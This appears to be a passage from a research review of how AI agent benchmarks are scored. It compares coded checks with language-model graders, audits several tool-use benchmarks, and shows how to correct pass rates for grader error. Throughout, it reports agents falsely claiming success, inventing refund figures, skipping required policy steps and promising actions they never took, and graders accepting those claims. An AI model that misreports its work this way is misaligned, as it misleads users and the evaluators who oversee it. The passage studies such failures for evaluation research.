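Coded checks need testing too. Before repairs, they agreed with people on only 85.2% of the same 120 runs. To find faults, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 easy tasks and had a language model judge the results independently. The model and the code disagreed on 159 tasks, and the code was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76. A language model's verdicts therefore exposed bugs in the original checks, even though the grader was less accurate than the finished ones.

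The comparison somewhat favours code, because Wei and colleagues designed the benchmark around things a program can inspect. They left out 17 tasks with requirements that code couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes.

### Fixed rules that reject valid work

Rules written in advance can also be too narrow. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, then tested 12 graders and the benchmarks' official rules against those labels. Their main measure was precision, the share of runs graded as passes that the experts had labelled successful.

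The best grader, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, and the worst had 52.5%. The official rules had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the rule failed the answer because it accepted only the name by itself.

Several of the graders' mistakes came from accepting an agent's false report of success. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put it in the cart, but the grader wrote that the agent had bought it. In another run, the agent opened the second item in the first row of a page and described it as the item in the second row, and the grader accepted the description.

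Neither method ranked the agents on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, in the same order as the experts:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as grader | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen, but Qwen scored higher under both the grader and the rules. The percentages correspond to 78 tasks, so the experts' gap is only seven tasks. The grader here ranked its own model, GPT-4o, below Qwen, which is the opposite of self-preference.

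Precision is a poor measure of graders' progress since 2025 because it depends on how often the agents succeed. If 30% of the runs in the test succeeded, the GPT-4o grader's true negative rate was about 0.85. On agents that succeed 80% of the time, the same grader would have a precision of about 96% without having improved.

### What a grader can tell from the trace

When nobody can write a state check, the trace is the next best evidence. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared the same grader with and without the trace. Agents had to find where a function or class is defined in 16 public Python projects, using tools that list folders and read files. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged 1,917 runs both ways, giving five verdicts each time.

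The two graders answered different questions, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the trace helps. The grader without the trace judged whether the answer was correct. Under the ordinary agent prompt, it was right 62.8% of the time. Only about 36% of the answers were correct, so a grader that failed every answer would have been right about 64% of the time. When the prompt told agents to rely only on files they had read, the grader without the trace was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 61% for failing every answer.

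The grader with the trace found that the tool outputs supported every claim in only 6.4% of answers. A program that looked for each name in the files the agent had read found support for 20.9% of answers. The two verdicts agreed barely more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.09).

For the two larger agents, the program classed about half of all answers as correct but unsupported. Some probably came from the model's memory, and others from folder listings, which the program doesn't accept as evidence. Whether a grader should pass such answers depends on whether it checks support or only correctness. For the train question, checking support is better, even if the trains did run on time.

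### Designs that reduce false passes

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, mostly at Microsoft, built a grader for web agents that they call the Universal Verifier. It differs from earlier graders in several ways:

- It writes a checklist from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did, so that the agent's behaviour can't shape the criteria.
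- It scores every screenshot for relevance to each item and examines the most relevant ones for that item, instead of putting them all into one prompt.
- It scores the checklist once from the agent's actions and again with the screenshots, which expose unsupported claims.
- It looks separately for side effects, such as an extra product in the cart.

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older graders, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside reviewers. They also reran the older graders on GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses.

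| Grader and model | False passes, own set | False fails, own set | False passes, outside set | False fails, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

False passes are a share of the failed runs and false fails a share of the successful ones.

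Changing the model reduced false passes more than changing the design did, although Rosset and colleagues credit the design more than the model. Moving WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cut the false-pass rate by 35 points on the first set and 32 on the second, and the new design cut it by another 9 and 20. But the newer model also marked more successful runs as failures, which the new design partly reversed on the first set.

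The outside set is the better test because Rosset and colleagues developed the grader on the first set, over 32 rounds of changes. On the outside set, the Universal Verifier's balanced accuracy was about 0.81, compared with 0.77 for WebVoyager on GPT-5.2. Only about 17 of those 106 runs were successes, so the false-fail rates are very uncertain. With so few successes, a grader that passes only 8% of failures has a precision of about 61%, lower than the best grader of 2025 had on its own test.

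People miss false successes too. After the outside reviewers read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Some of these changes may reflect how persuasive the reasoning was, but most came after it identified a failure that the reviewer had missed.

A stricter grader can cut a published pass rate by about half. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Microsoft's small agent Fara-7B scored 74.6% with the original grader and 37.9% with the Universal Verifier, while a GPT-5 agent fell from 90.6% to 71.0%. The stricter figures aren't the true success rates, since the Universal Verifier failed about a third of the good runs in both labelled sets. The runs in those sets all came from Fara-7B, and the verifier's error rates must be different for GPT-5, because a grader that failed 32% of good runs and passed almost no bad ones could pass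 at most about 68% of all runs.

### Simple graders on smartphones

Wang and colleagues found less benefit from elaborate designs when they tested graders on 931 smartphone runs. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9% across combinations of six grading methods and five models. Their simple method, one prompt with 48 screenshots, was significantly more accurate than a purpose-built method in 15 of 25 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. WebJudge was 3.1 percentage points less accurate than the simple method and used 20 times as many tokens. One of the two weakest methods splits each task into sub-goals and checks them separately, so a checklist alone doesn't guarantee better grading.

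This agrees better with Rosset and colleagues' results on their outside set than with their conclusions. WebVoyager is also fairly simple and sends its screenshots in one prompt, and with a strong model it came within four points of the Universal Verifier's balanced accuracy. The Universal Verifier's elaborate design mainly reduced false passes, but it also increased false fails.

The choice of model affects which kind of error is more common. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five purpose-built methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were false fails, often because the grader relied on the last screenshot and missed a success earlier in the run. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were false passes. Qwen often accepted partly finished work or ignored a condition in the request, such as finding the *nearest* parking lot.

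A higher voting threshold can also reduce false passes. With GPT-5-mini running all six methods, requiring three approvals to pass a run gave a TPR of 0.93 and a TNR of about 0.88. Requiring five raised the TNR to about 0.96, which cut false passes from roughly 51 to 17 of the 439 failures, but the TPR fell to 0.67.

A grader that gives fewer false passes does not necessarily rank agents better. Across the 30 combinations of method and model, precision had a correlation of 0.00 with how closely the resulting ranking matched the human one, while balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.87. A team that wants to catch false successes before release may prefer the stricter threshold, but a balanced grader is safer for comparing agents.

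### The right result by the wrong procedure

A state check can also pass an agent that leaves the database exactly as it should be but behaves badly along the way. The agent might cancel the right booking without doing a required check, or quote the customer a refund amount it made up.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. GPT-5 read each full conversation along with the company's policy and checked six requirements. The agent must follow the policy, describe it correctly, report data accurately, do what it claims to have done, respect the user's wishes and answer the user's questions. A success counts only if the agent meets all six.

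| Agent | Retail, result only | Retail, all six met | Airline, result only | Airline, all six met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one requirement. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on results alone but lower once the requirements also counted.

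Many of the violations were false statements rather than forbidden actions. Among Mistral's airline violations, 55% were misstatements of the policy or invented or wrong data, such as miscalculated refunds. GPT-5's most common violation was breaking the policy through its actions (35%). Sometimes, after the user had confirmed an action, GPT-5 promised to carry it out but never called the tool. The six-part test treats all violations as equally serious, so a slightly wrong description of the policy cancels a success just as an unauthorised refund does.

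Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each agent. This shows that the grader raised few false alarms, but not how many violations it missed. GPT-5 also graded its own work, so its total may be too low, but this doesn't affect Kimi's lead over Mistral.

A program can replace the grader when the procedure is clearly defined. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez wrote rules for which tools an agent must call, how often and in what order, and tested seven models on arithmetic tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer 94.4% of the time but followed the rule on the overall order of calls only 15.3% of the time. Qwen3-Next-80B followed that rule 68.6% of the time but got only 43.3% of the answers right. Some violations came from agents running calls in parallel when the procedure listed them one after another. That may be harmless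 when the calls only read data, but issuing a refund before checking whether the customer was entitled to one would be a serious fault.

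## An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks against human reviewers

The pass rates that benchmarks publish can be wrong, whether they come from coded checks or model graders. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three people review 496 agent runs from four tool-use benchmarks. The reviewers disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

Two of the benchmarks use code to grade agents. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, compares an agent's calls and the resulting state of a simulated system with the expected ones. τ²-bench compares the resulting database with the expected one and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information. The other two use a language model as the grader, and their agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software.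 In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), the grader checks which facts from a reference list the answer covers. In *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it reads the agent's trace for each of 95 everyday tasks.

| Benchmark | Scored by | Agent | Runs | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Code | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 90% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model grader | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 87% |
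| BFCL v4 | Code | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model grader | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 69% |

Neither method comes out ahead. The gap between MCP-Atlas and BFCL is small enough to be chance, and the tasks differ anyway.

The effect on the pass rates is harder to work out, because the audit separates false passes from false fails only for τ²-bench. Eight false fails and three false passes made Kimi's score on that benchmark 4.5 points too low. The 29 errors on LiveMCPBench could have moved MiniMax's score by up to 30 points in either direction, or hardly at all. The audit also tested only one agent on each benchmark, so it can't show whether grading errors changed a ranking.

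The human labels have weaknesses too. The review took 89 hours, or about 10.8 minutes per run. If all three reviewers read every run, each averaged less than four minutes per run, which isn't long for a full trace. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed with each other or whether they saw the official verdict before giving their own.

### A correct answer of $708 and a return that never happened

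Coded checks tend to err by being too literal. In a sample of 50 BFCL tasks, the code failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final state didn't match the expected one. In some of those 20, the agent had skipped a required action. In others, the state differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request, or BFCL ended the run before a later turn in which the agent would have corrected the problem. The audit doesn't give the number in each group.

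The best-documented error comes from τ²-bench. A customer asks an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306. The agent makes all five expected tool calls, leaves the database in the correct state and tells the customer that the total is $708. But the benchmark fails the run because it checks the agent's reply for "1628", a total that includes flights the customer had asked to cancel.

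The mistake here is in the answer key, so replacing the code with a model grader might not have helped. Krumdick and colleagues found that model graders also often fail correct answers when given a faulty reference answer.

In the second case, a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transfers the customer to a human colleague without calling the return tool. The run passes because the database stays unchanged, which matches the answer key. The reviewers counted this as a false pass because neither order had been returned.

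That verdict is open to dispute. In an earlier audit, *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) corrected what may be the same task. They removed a return from the task's answer key because an agent shouldn't take irreversible actions once the customer is being handed to a person. If it is the same task, the benchmark's pass was intended.

A check that the database is unchanged passes both an agent that justifiably refuses a request and one that does nothing. To keep only tasks on which errors would show up in the database, *ReIn* (2026) dropped the τ-bench tasks whose answer key changes nothing, along with those that had no answer key or required a transfer to a human. This left 27 of 50 airline tasks and 71 of 115 retail tasks.

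### What happened when Amazon corrected the answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues estimated that faulty answer keys had capped scores on the original τ-bench at about 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the retail ones. One key required the agent to exchange a product for the identical product, which the shop's rules forbid. Many requests were also ambiguous. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the benchmark accepted only one.

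They repaired the keys, clarified the requests and ran three agents again. These are the airline results, averaged over three runs:

| Agent | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 Thinking 235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the corrected tasks. The original differences were small enough to be noise, but GPT-5's new 20-point lead over Qwen probably isn't. The faulty benchmark had hidden a large difference between the two. Some of the change may come from the clearer requests rather than the better answer keys.

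Sierra, which makes the benchmark, adopted fixes from Amazon's audit and from other contributors, including Anthropic, in *𝜏³-Bench*. The systems-analysis.ru encyclopedia entry *Τ bench* dates that release to March 2026, before the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, so it isn't a reply to them. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't state which revision of τ²-bench they tested, and some of the faults they describe may already have been fixed. None of the four benchmarks' makers seems to have answered their audit publicly.

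Old versions still circulate, however. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks warns that 24 of the 50 have known faults in grading or wording, and points readers to a cleaned set of 26.

### Running LiveMCPBench 23 times

LiveMCPBench had the lowest agreement, and its scores were also unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same set-up 23 times on all 95 tasks. The pass rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. The mean was 69.4% and the standard deviation was 5.4 points.

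One possible reason is that the grader writes new criteria for each task on every run. It reads the request, lists the key points that an answer must satisfy, and judges the agent's work against that list. For the question about the train from Ghent to Mechelen, one list might require the answer to "say whether there are disruptions", which the agent's unsupported claim satisfies. Another might require it to "report disruptions found by the tool", which the same answer fails. Repeated votes on a fixed answer don't capture this variation if every vote uses the same criteria.

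But the agent also ran again each time, so its successes and failures varied. The audit's method section attributes the spread solely to evaluation, while the appendix correctly attributes it to both evaluation and the agent.

A simple calculation shows how much variation to expect if each task's outcome is independent of the others. If task i passes with probability pᵢ, the standard deviation of the pass rate over n tasks is

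**√(p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)) / n**

For a given mean, the standard error of the pass rate is largest when every task has the same chance of passing. With 95 tasks and a mean of 69.4%, it is at most √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 percentage points.

The observed 5.4 is slightly higher. That excess could be due to chance, because 23 runs only narrow the standard deviation to between about 4.2 and 7.6 points. But real tasks don't all have the same chance of passing, so the expected standard deviation should be well below the maximum. If 63 of the tasks always gave the same result and the other 32 each had a 50% chance of passing, it would be only 3.0 points.

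A single cause may therefore have shifted many results in the same run. Many of the tasks depend on live information, such as news and share prices, so an outage at one popular source could make several tasks fail at once. A change to one of the models between runs could have a similar effect. Results for each task would help to settle this, but the audit doesn't publish them.

Whatever the cause, one run isn't enough to compare similar agents. If both agents' scores vary this much, the gap between single runs has to reach about 15 points before it is twice its standard error. With five independent runs each, the gap between their averages has to reach about 7 points. The 18.9-point range is less useful because a range tends to grow with more runs.

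### Separating the grader from the agent

To measure how much of the variation between runs comes from the grader, researchers would have to grade the same agent traces repeatedly in two ways. Reusing one list of criteria would show how much the verdicts vary by themselves, and writing a new list each time would show how much the criteria add. The remaining variation in full reruns would come from the agent and its tools. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe this test but didn't run it. Their software stores every trace, so they could do it without rerunning the agent.

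Mo and colleagues did part of this by having a second grader, Qwen2.5-72B, mark the traces that DeepSeek-V3 had graded. The top three of 12 agents kept their places, but the difference between the graders varied by agent. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by 1.1 points and GPT-4.1 mini's by 12.6.

The 23 reruns also didn't use the grading method that Mo and colleagues recommend, which is DeepSeek-V3 with a fixed list of key points that people have checked. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the version in OpenBench, a toolkit from the chip company Groq. That version uses the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which writes its own list of key points, and it uses the human-written list only if the model fails to produce one. Groq promised a single standard implementation of every benchmark in its *OpenBench* announcement, but this one differs from the original in both the grader and the criteria. The audit's finding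 therefore applies to OpenBench's LiveMCPBench, and the original may be more stable.

### The makers' own check of LiveMCPBench

Mo and colleagues had already compared their grader with human reviewers, using runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They give DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human reviewers as 81.05% in some places and 78.95% in another. The first figure is 77 of Sonnet's 95 runs, and the second matches 150 of the 190 runs by both agents.

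Their published pass rates and F1 scores (F1 combines false passes and false fails into one number) are enough to work out the errors of each kind:

| Agent | Grader's pass rate | Human success rate | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.9% | 70.5% | 13 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.5% | 66.3% | 13 | 9 |

The grader passed 26 of the 60 failed runs, so its true negative rate was only 0.57, compared with a true positive rate of 0.89. Sonnet's lead over Opus shrinks from eight tasks to four under human labels. Mo and colleagues conclude that the method is dependable with a suitable grader, but this seems too favorable because the headline score was 8 points too high. They attribute 45% of the errors to the grader accepting an agent's mistaken belief that it had finished.

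A vote of ten graders on Sonnet's runs agreed with human reviewers 77.9% of the time, slightly less often than DeepSeek-V3 did alone. This is consistent with the results for other panels.

GPT-4.1 mini agreed with people about 75% of the time in the same tests. The audit's 69% is within sampling error of that, so a weaker grader could explain much of the shortfall even if the changing criteria had no effect.

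Model-written criteria can be as good as human ones. On Sonnet's runs, most graders agreed with people more often when they used a model's key points, although DeepSeek-V3 did best with the human list. In one task, the agent must produce a PDF report on reading trends, with a word cloud. The model's list repeats the requirements in the request. The human list describes the steps one person took, including creating a Word document and converting it to PDF, so a strict grader could fail an agent that wrote the PDF directly. Having a model draft the criteria once, then using the same criteria for every run, would avoid this problem and keep the grading consistent.

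Some of the 29 disagreements may also reflect different rules. Under Mo and colleagues' prompt, the grader must fail an agent that relies on its own knowledge instead of a tool, even if the answer is right. The audit's reviewers judged whether the agent achieved the user's goal. If OpenBench kept the original rule, failing a correct answer from memory would count as a grading error in the audit, even though the grader had followed its instructions.

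MCP-Atlas grades an answer by checking its claims. Before the audit appeared, *MCP-Atlas* had argued that an answer's style can influence LiveMCPBench's overall verdicts and make results less reproducible. The higher agreement for MCP-Atlas is consistent with that criticism but doesn't confirm it, because the two benchmarks use different tasks. Checking only an answer's claims also doesn't show whether the agent got them from a tool.

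### Coded checks first, and a grader for the rest

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose an alternative called Tool-Veritas. Each task comes with coded checks on the result, for example that a file exists or a calendar contains a new event. After every turn, the benchmark runs the checks for that turn, and the agent can't pass the task if a required check fails. A model grader then judges only what code can't check reliably, such as whether the agent explained the outcome properly, and it can fail a run that met all the coded checks. If a tool call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records these corrections separately.

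*MCP-Bench* (2025) had already paired coded rules with a model grader. Tool-Veritas adds a strict order between them, which stops an agent from passing with a persuasive message when it never did the work.

Six agents attempted 70 tasks each. The official verdict matched the human one on 401 of the 420 runs (95.5%), and the 19 errors were all false fails.

| Agent | Passed by Tool-Veritas | Passed by people |
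|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |
| Total | 346 | 365 |

The human reviewers passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The absence of false passes is more impressive, but it is based on 55 failed runs, 29 of them from Llama 3.1 8B, so the true rate of false passes could still be around 5%.

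The false fails were also spread unevenly across agents. Human reviewers passed Sonnet and MiniMax M3 equally often, but Tool-Veritas put Sonnet four tasks ahead. It also put GPT-4o mini four tasks behind GLM-5, although reviewers had scored the two the same. The numbers are small, but they show that coded checks can favour one agent over another even without bias from a model grader.

Vaghasiya and colleagues compare the 95.5% with the lower agreement on the four audited benchmarks, but acknowledge that the tasks and agents differ. Even GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded on 64 of the 70 tasks, so the tasks were probably easy to complete and perhaps easy to judge. The team was also evaluating its own design. Two of its four members work at CoreThink, whose tool-calling system features in *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), a paper that tests models on BFCL and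 τ-bench. The company therefore has an interest in how such benchmarks are scored.

OpenComputer, by Wei and colleagues, provides better support for coded checks. It used both code and a model to grade the same runs, and the code's verdicts matched people's more often. However, its tasks were also limited to ones that code could check.

The results provide very little evidence about the model grader, the second half of the design. Of the 348 runs that met all the coded checks, only two failed overall, so the grader changed at most two verdicts. On a request like the train question, which changes no stored data, code could confirm that the agent called the timetable and disruption tools, but the grader would still have to judge whether the tools' output supported the answer.

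## Checking a grader against people and correcting the pass rate

A team that knows its grader's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) can calculate the agent's true success rate from the reported pass rate. The TPR and TNR have to come from human labels, so the reliability of the corrected figure depends on how well the human check was done.

Four benchmarks include such a check. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that read images and then act in simulated phone apps. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about the contents of long agent traces. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has agents do everyday tasks in folders of messy and conflicting files. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests models on South Korean fire-safety law.

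| | Ma and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Koc and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-32B | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-4o |
| Labelled sample | 100 runs by five agent set-ups | 300 answers by GPT-5.2 | 278 verdicts on single criteria | Answers by GPT-4o, in percentages only |
| Reviewers | Three experts | At least two per answer | One or more per verdict | Two of the authors |
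| Agreement between people | 89% (kappa 0.78) | – | – | Kappa 0.88 |
| Grader's agreement with people | 86% | 92.7% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| Grader's kappa | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| False passes | 2 of 56 failures (4%) | 7 of 95 (7%) | 12 of 76 (16%) | 3% of failures |
| False fails | 12 of 44 successes (27%) | 15 of 205 (7%) | 16 of 202 (8%) | 15% of successes |

Two of the grader kappas, 0.83 and 0.74, can be calculated from the published error counts. The graders have similar agreement rates, from 86% to 93%, but the share of good answers they failed ranges from 7% to 27%.

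### Strict graders and strict rules

The graders in the first and last columns are clearly stricter than people, while the one in *AMA-Bench* makes both kinds of error equally often. The *ShellBench* figures need reweighting before they can show whether its grader is stricter or more lenient than people.

Chae and colleagues' grader compares each answer with a reference answer, an official reply from South Korea's National Fire Agency. They say that false fails occurred mostly where the reference answer was brief, because GPT-4o marked down answers that went into more detail. They also describe the opposite case, an answer that was right but less specific than it could have been. They don't count either kind, and they didn't test their explanation by regrading the same answers against fuller reference answers.

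Giving a grader a reference answer doesn't seem to be enough to make it strict. The grader in *AMA-Bench* is also given one and also has to judge completeness, yet it failed only 7% of the good answers. The benchmark's annotators wrote each question and answer together and made sure that explicit evidence in the trace supported the answer, whereas the fire agency's officers were replying to members of the public. References written for grading probably cause fewer false fails, although the two benchmarks also used different graders.

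Narrow criteria are another possible cause. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a run passes only if the grader approves all five of its criteria: task completion, following instructions, valid tool use, no side effects and accurate information. The reviewers gave a single overall verdict. Each extra criterion gives the grader another chance to fail a good run. But the choice of model matters at least as much, as a comparison of four graders on the same 100 runs shows:

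| Grader | Agreement | False passes, of 56 | False fails, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 2 | 18 |

With the same criteria, Sonnet failed four times as many good runs as Qwen. Ma and colleagues made Sonnet their default because they preferred a grader that rarely passes failed runs. They call Sonnet the most conservative of the candidates, but GPT-5.4 is stricter.

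A strict rule can also lower a pass rate without any grading error. One *ShellBench* task asks for a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and for the files that determine the budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed all nine checks. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. A human reviewer applying the same nine checks would also fail those 518 attempts, so comparing the grader's verdicts with a person's on each check can't reveal that a rule is too strict. Reviewers need to judge separately whether the answer would have satisfied a user.

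### What a sound check needs

Reviewers should judge answers without seeing the grader's verdict, as they did in the studies by Ma and colleagues and by Koc and colleagues. A grader's explanation can sway people. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, outside reviewers changed verdicts after reading the grader's reasoning, and this influence may explain some of those changes.

Reviewers also need enough information to find mistakes that don't show up in the grader's input. Ma and colleagues gave their reviewers exactly what the grader received, which makes the comparison fair. But if that input leaves out an important tool output, the reviewers will miss the same failures as the grader, and the grader will look more accurate than it is.

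A team needs many failed answers to measure a TNR, however large the whole sample is. *MM-ToolSandBox* has a language model play the user, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also grades whether this simulated user behaved sensibly. A reviewer found only 10 bad simulations in 100. The grader caught four of them, and it agreed with the reviewer 77% of the time, less often than a grader that passed everything would have (90%). With so few failures, its TNR could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.69. Ma and colleagues conclude that their graders are reliable, but these labels don't support that conclusion for the grader of simulated users.

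Measuring a TNR of about 0.80 to within 5 points takes about 250 failed answers. If an agent fails 10% of its tasks, a random sample would need about 2,500 answers to contain that many. Picking extra answers that the grader failed reduces the number to check, since more of those will be real failures. The team then has to reweight the results, because a sample chosen by verdict doesn't have the normal mix of passes and fails.

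Koc and colleagues sampled partly by verdict. People confirmed 186 of the grader's 198 passes and 64 of its 80 fails. What these counts imply depends on how often the grader passes a criterion across the whole benchmark:

| Share of all criteria that the grader passes | TPR | TNR | Share that people would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71%, as in the sample | 0.92 | 0.84 | 73% |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.59 | 87% |

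The 90% is a guess, though it roughly fits a benchmark with seven or eight criteria per task and an overall pass rate of 43%. The grader is slightly too strict in the first row and slightly too lenient in the second.

A false fail on any one criterion fails the whole task. If errors are independent, an attempt that truly meets a task's eight criteria would pass all eight about 83% of the time with the second row's TPR, but only 52% with the first row's. Koc and colleagues didn't compare verdicts on whole tasks, so readers can't use this check to correct the published pass rates.

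The sample labelled by people should include answers from every agent in the comparison. All 300 labelled answers in *AMA-Bench* came from GPT-5.2, but the main comparison is between memory systems built on Qwen3-32B, which is also the grader. The human check therefore doesn't test whether Qwen3-32B favours its own answers. Zhao and colleagues found that their own system stayed ahead of the five others they retested when another model replaced Qwen3-32B as the agent, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for its lead. They also compared the grader with four others on the 300 answers and found 85% to 93% agreement, but graders can agree and still be wrong.

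Ma and colleagues did better by labelling 20 runs from each of five set-ups, but with 20 runs per set-up, a team can detect only very large differences in how a grader treats different agents.

If a team measures a grader's error rates on the same labels it used to tune the prompt or choose the grader, the rates will look too low, because those choices partly fit chance features of the sample. Rosset and colleagues' grader passed 1% of failures on the runs they used to develop it and 8% on outside runs. Ma and colleagues' error rates may have the same bias, since they chose Sonnet partly for its agreement with people, but the effect should be small because they had few candidates. A team can avoid this bias by measuring error on labels set aside until the grader and its prompt are final.

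TPR and TNR also need their own intervals. Sonnet's TPR is 0.73, with a wide 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.84 because it was estimated from only 44 successes. Its TNR is 0.96, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.99.

### When people disagree with each other

Ma and colleagues' three reviewers agreed with each other on 89.3% of runs, on average. If each reviewer errs independently and equally often, each is wrong about 5.7% of the time. A perfect grader would then match a single reviewer on about 94.3% of runs, and the team would mistake the other 5.7% for grading errors. The majority vote of three such reviewers would be wrong about 1% of the time, so a perfect grader would match it on about 99% of runs.

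Ma and colleagues describe the reviewers' kappa of 0.782 as a ceiling for the grader. The grader could exceed it, because they compared the grader with the reviewers' majority verdict, which is more reliable than any single reviewer.

Labelling mistakes distort the measured TNR most when failures are rare. Suppose 95% of answers are good and a single reviewer errs 5.7% of the time. The reviewer fails about 10% of the answers, but more than half of those are good. A perfect grader would pass those good answers, so its measured TNR would be 0.47.

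Extra reviewers can't settle a question that the instructions leave open. If careful people disagree about whether an honest report of a timeout completes the train task, there is no true label for a grader to match, and the team has to decide what should count as a pass. Leaving out disputed items hides the problem and makes the grader look a little better. Koc and colleagues dropped the 12 of 290 verdicts that had no majority label. Agreement on all 290 would be between 86% and 90%, depending on how those 12 were labeled.

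### Working back to the true success rate

The observed pass rate is (1 − TNR) + g × (TPR + TNR − 1), where g is the agent's true success rate. Subtracting the first term from both sides and dividing by the factor that multiplies g gives

**g = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)**

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders.

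Suppose Sonnet, the default grader in *MM-ToolSandBox*, passes 50% of an agent's answers. Sonnet's TPR is 32/44, or 0.727, and its TNR is 54/56, or 0.964. The corrected pass rate is (0.500 + 0.964 − 1) / (0.727 + 0.964 − 1) = 0.464 / 0.692, or 67%. If 67 of every 100 answers are successes, Sonnet would pass about 49 of them (72.7%) and about 1 of the 33 failures (3.6%), which adds up to the observed 50.

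The formula raises the pass rate of the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, from 48.8% to 65%. This matters for the paper's headline result, that even the best model succeeds less than half the time. The weakest model, Qwen 3.5-4B, stays at 11.6%, because at that level the false passes and false fails cancel out. Ma and colleagues recommend reading their scores as lower bounds, which fits all but the weakest agents.

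They also regraded every run with two other models, so the correction can be repeated with each grader's own error rates:

| Grader | Reported pass rate for Opus | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65% | 50% to 81% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 53.5% | 55% | 41% to 69% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 58.5% | 54% | 43% to 65% |

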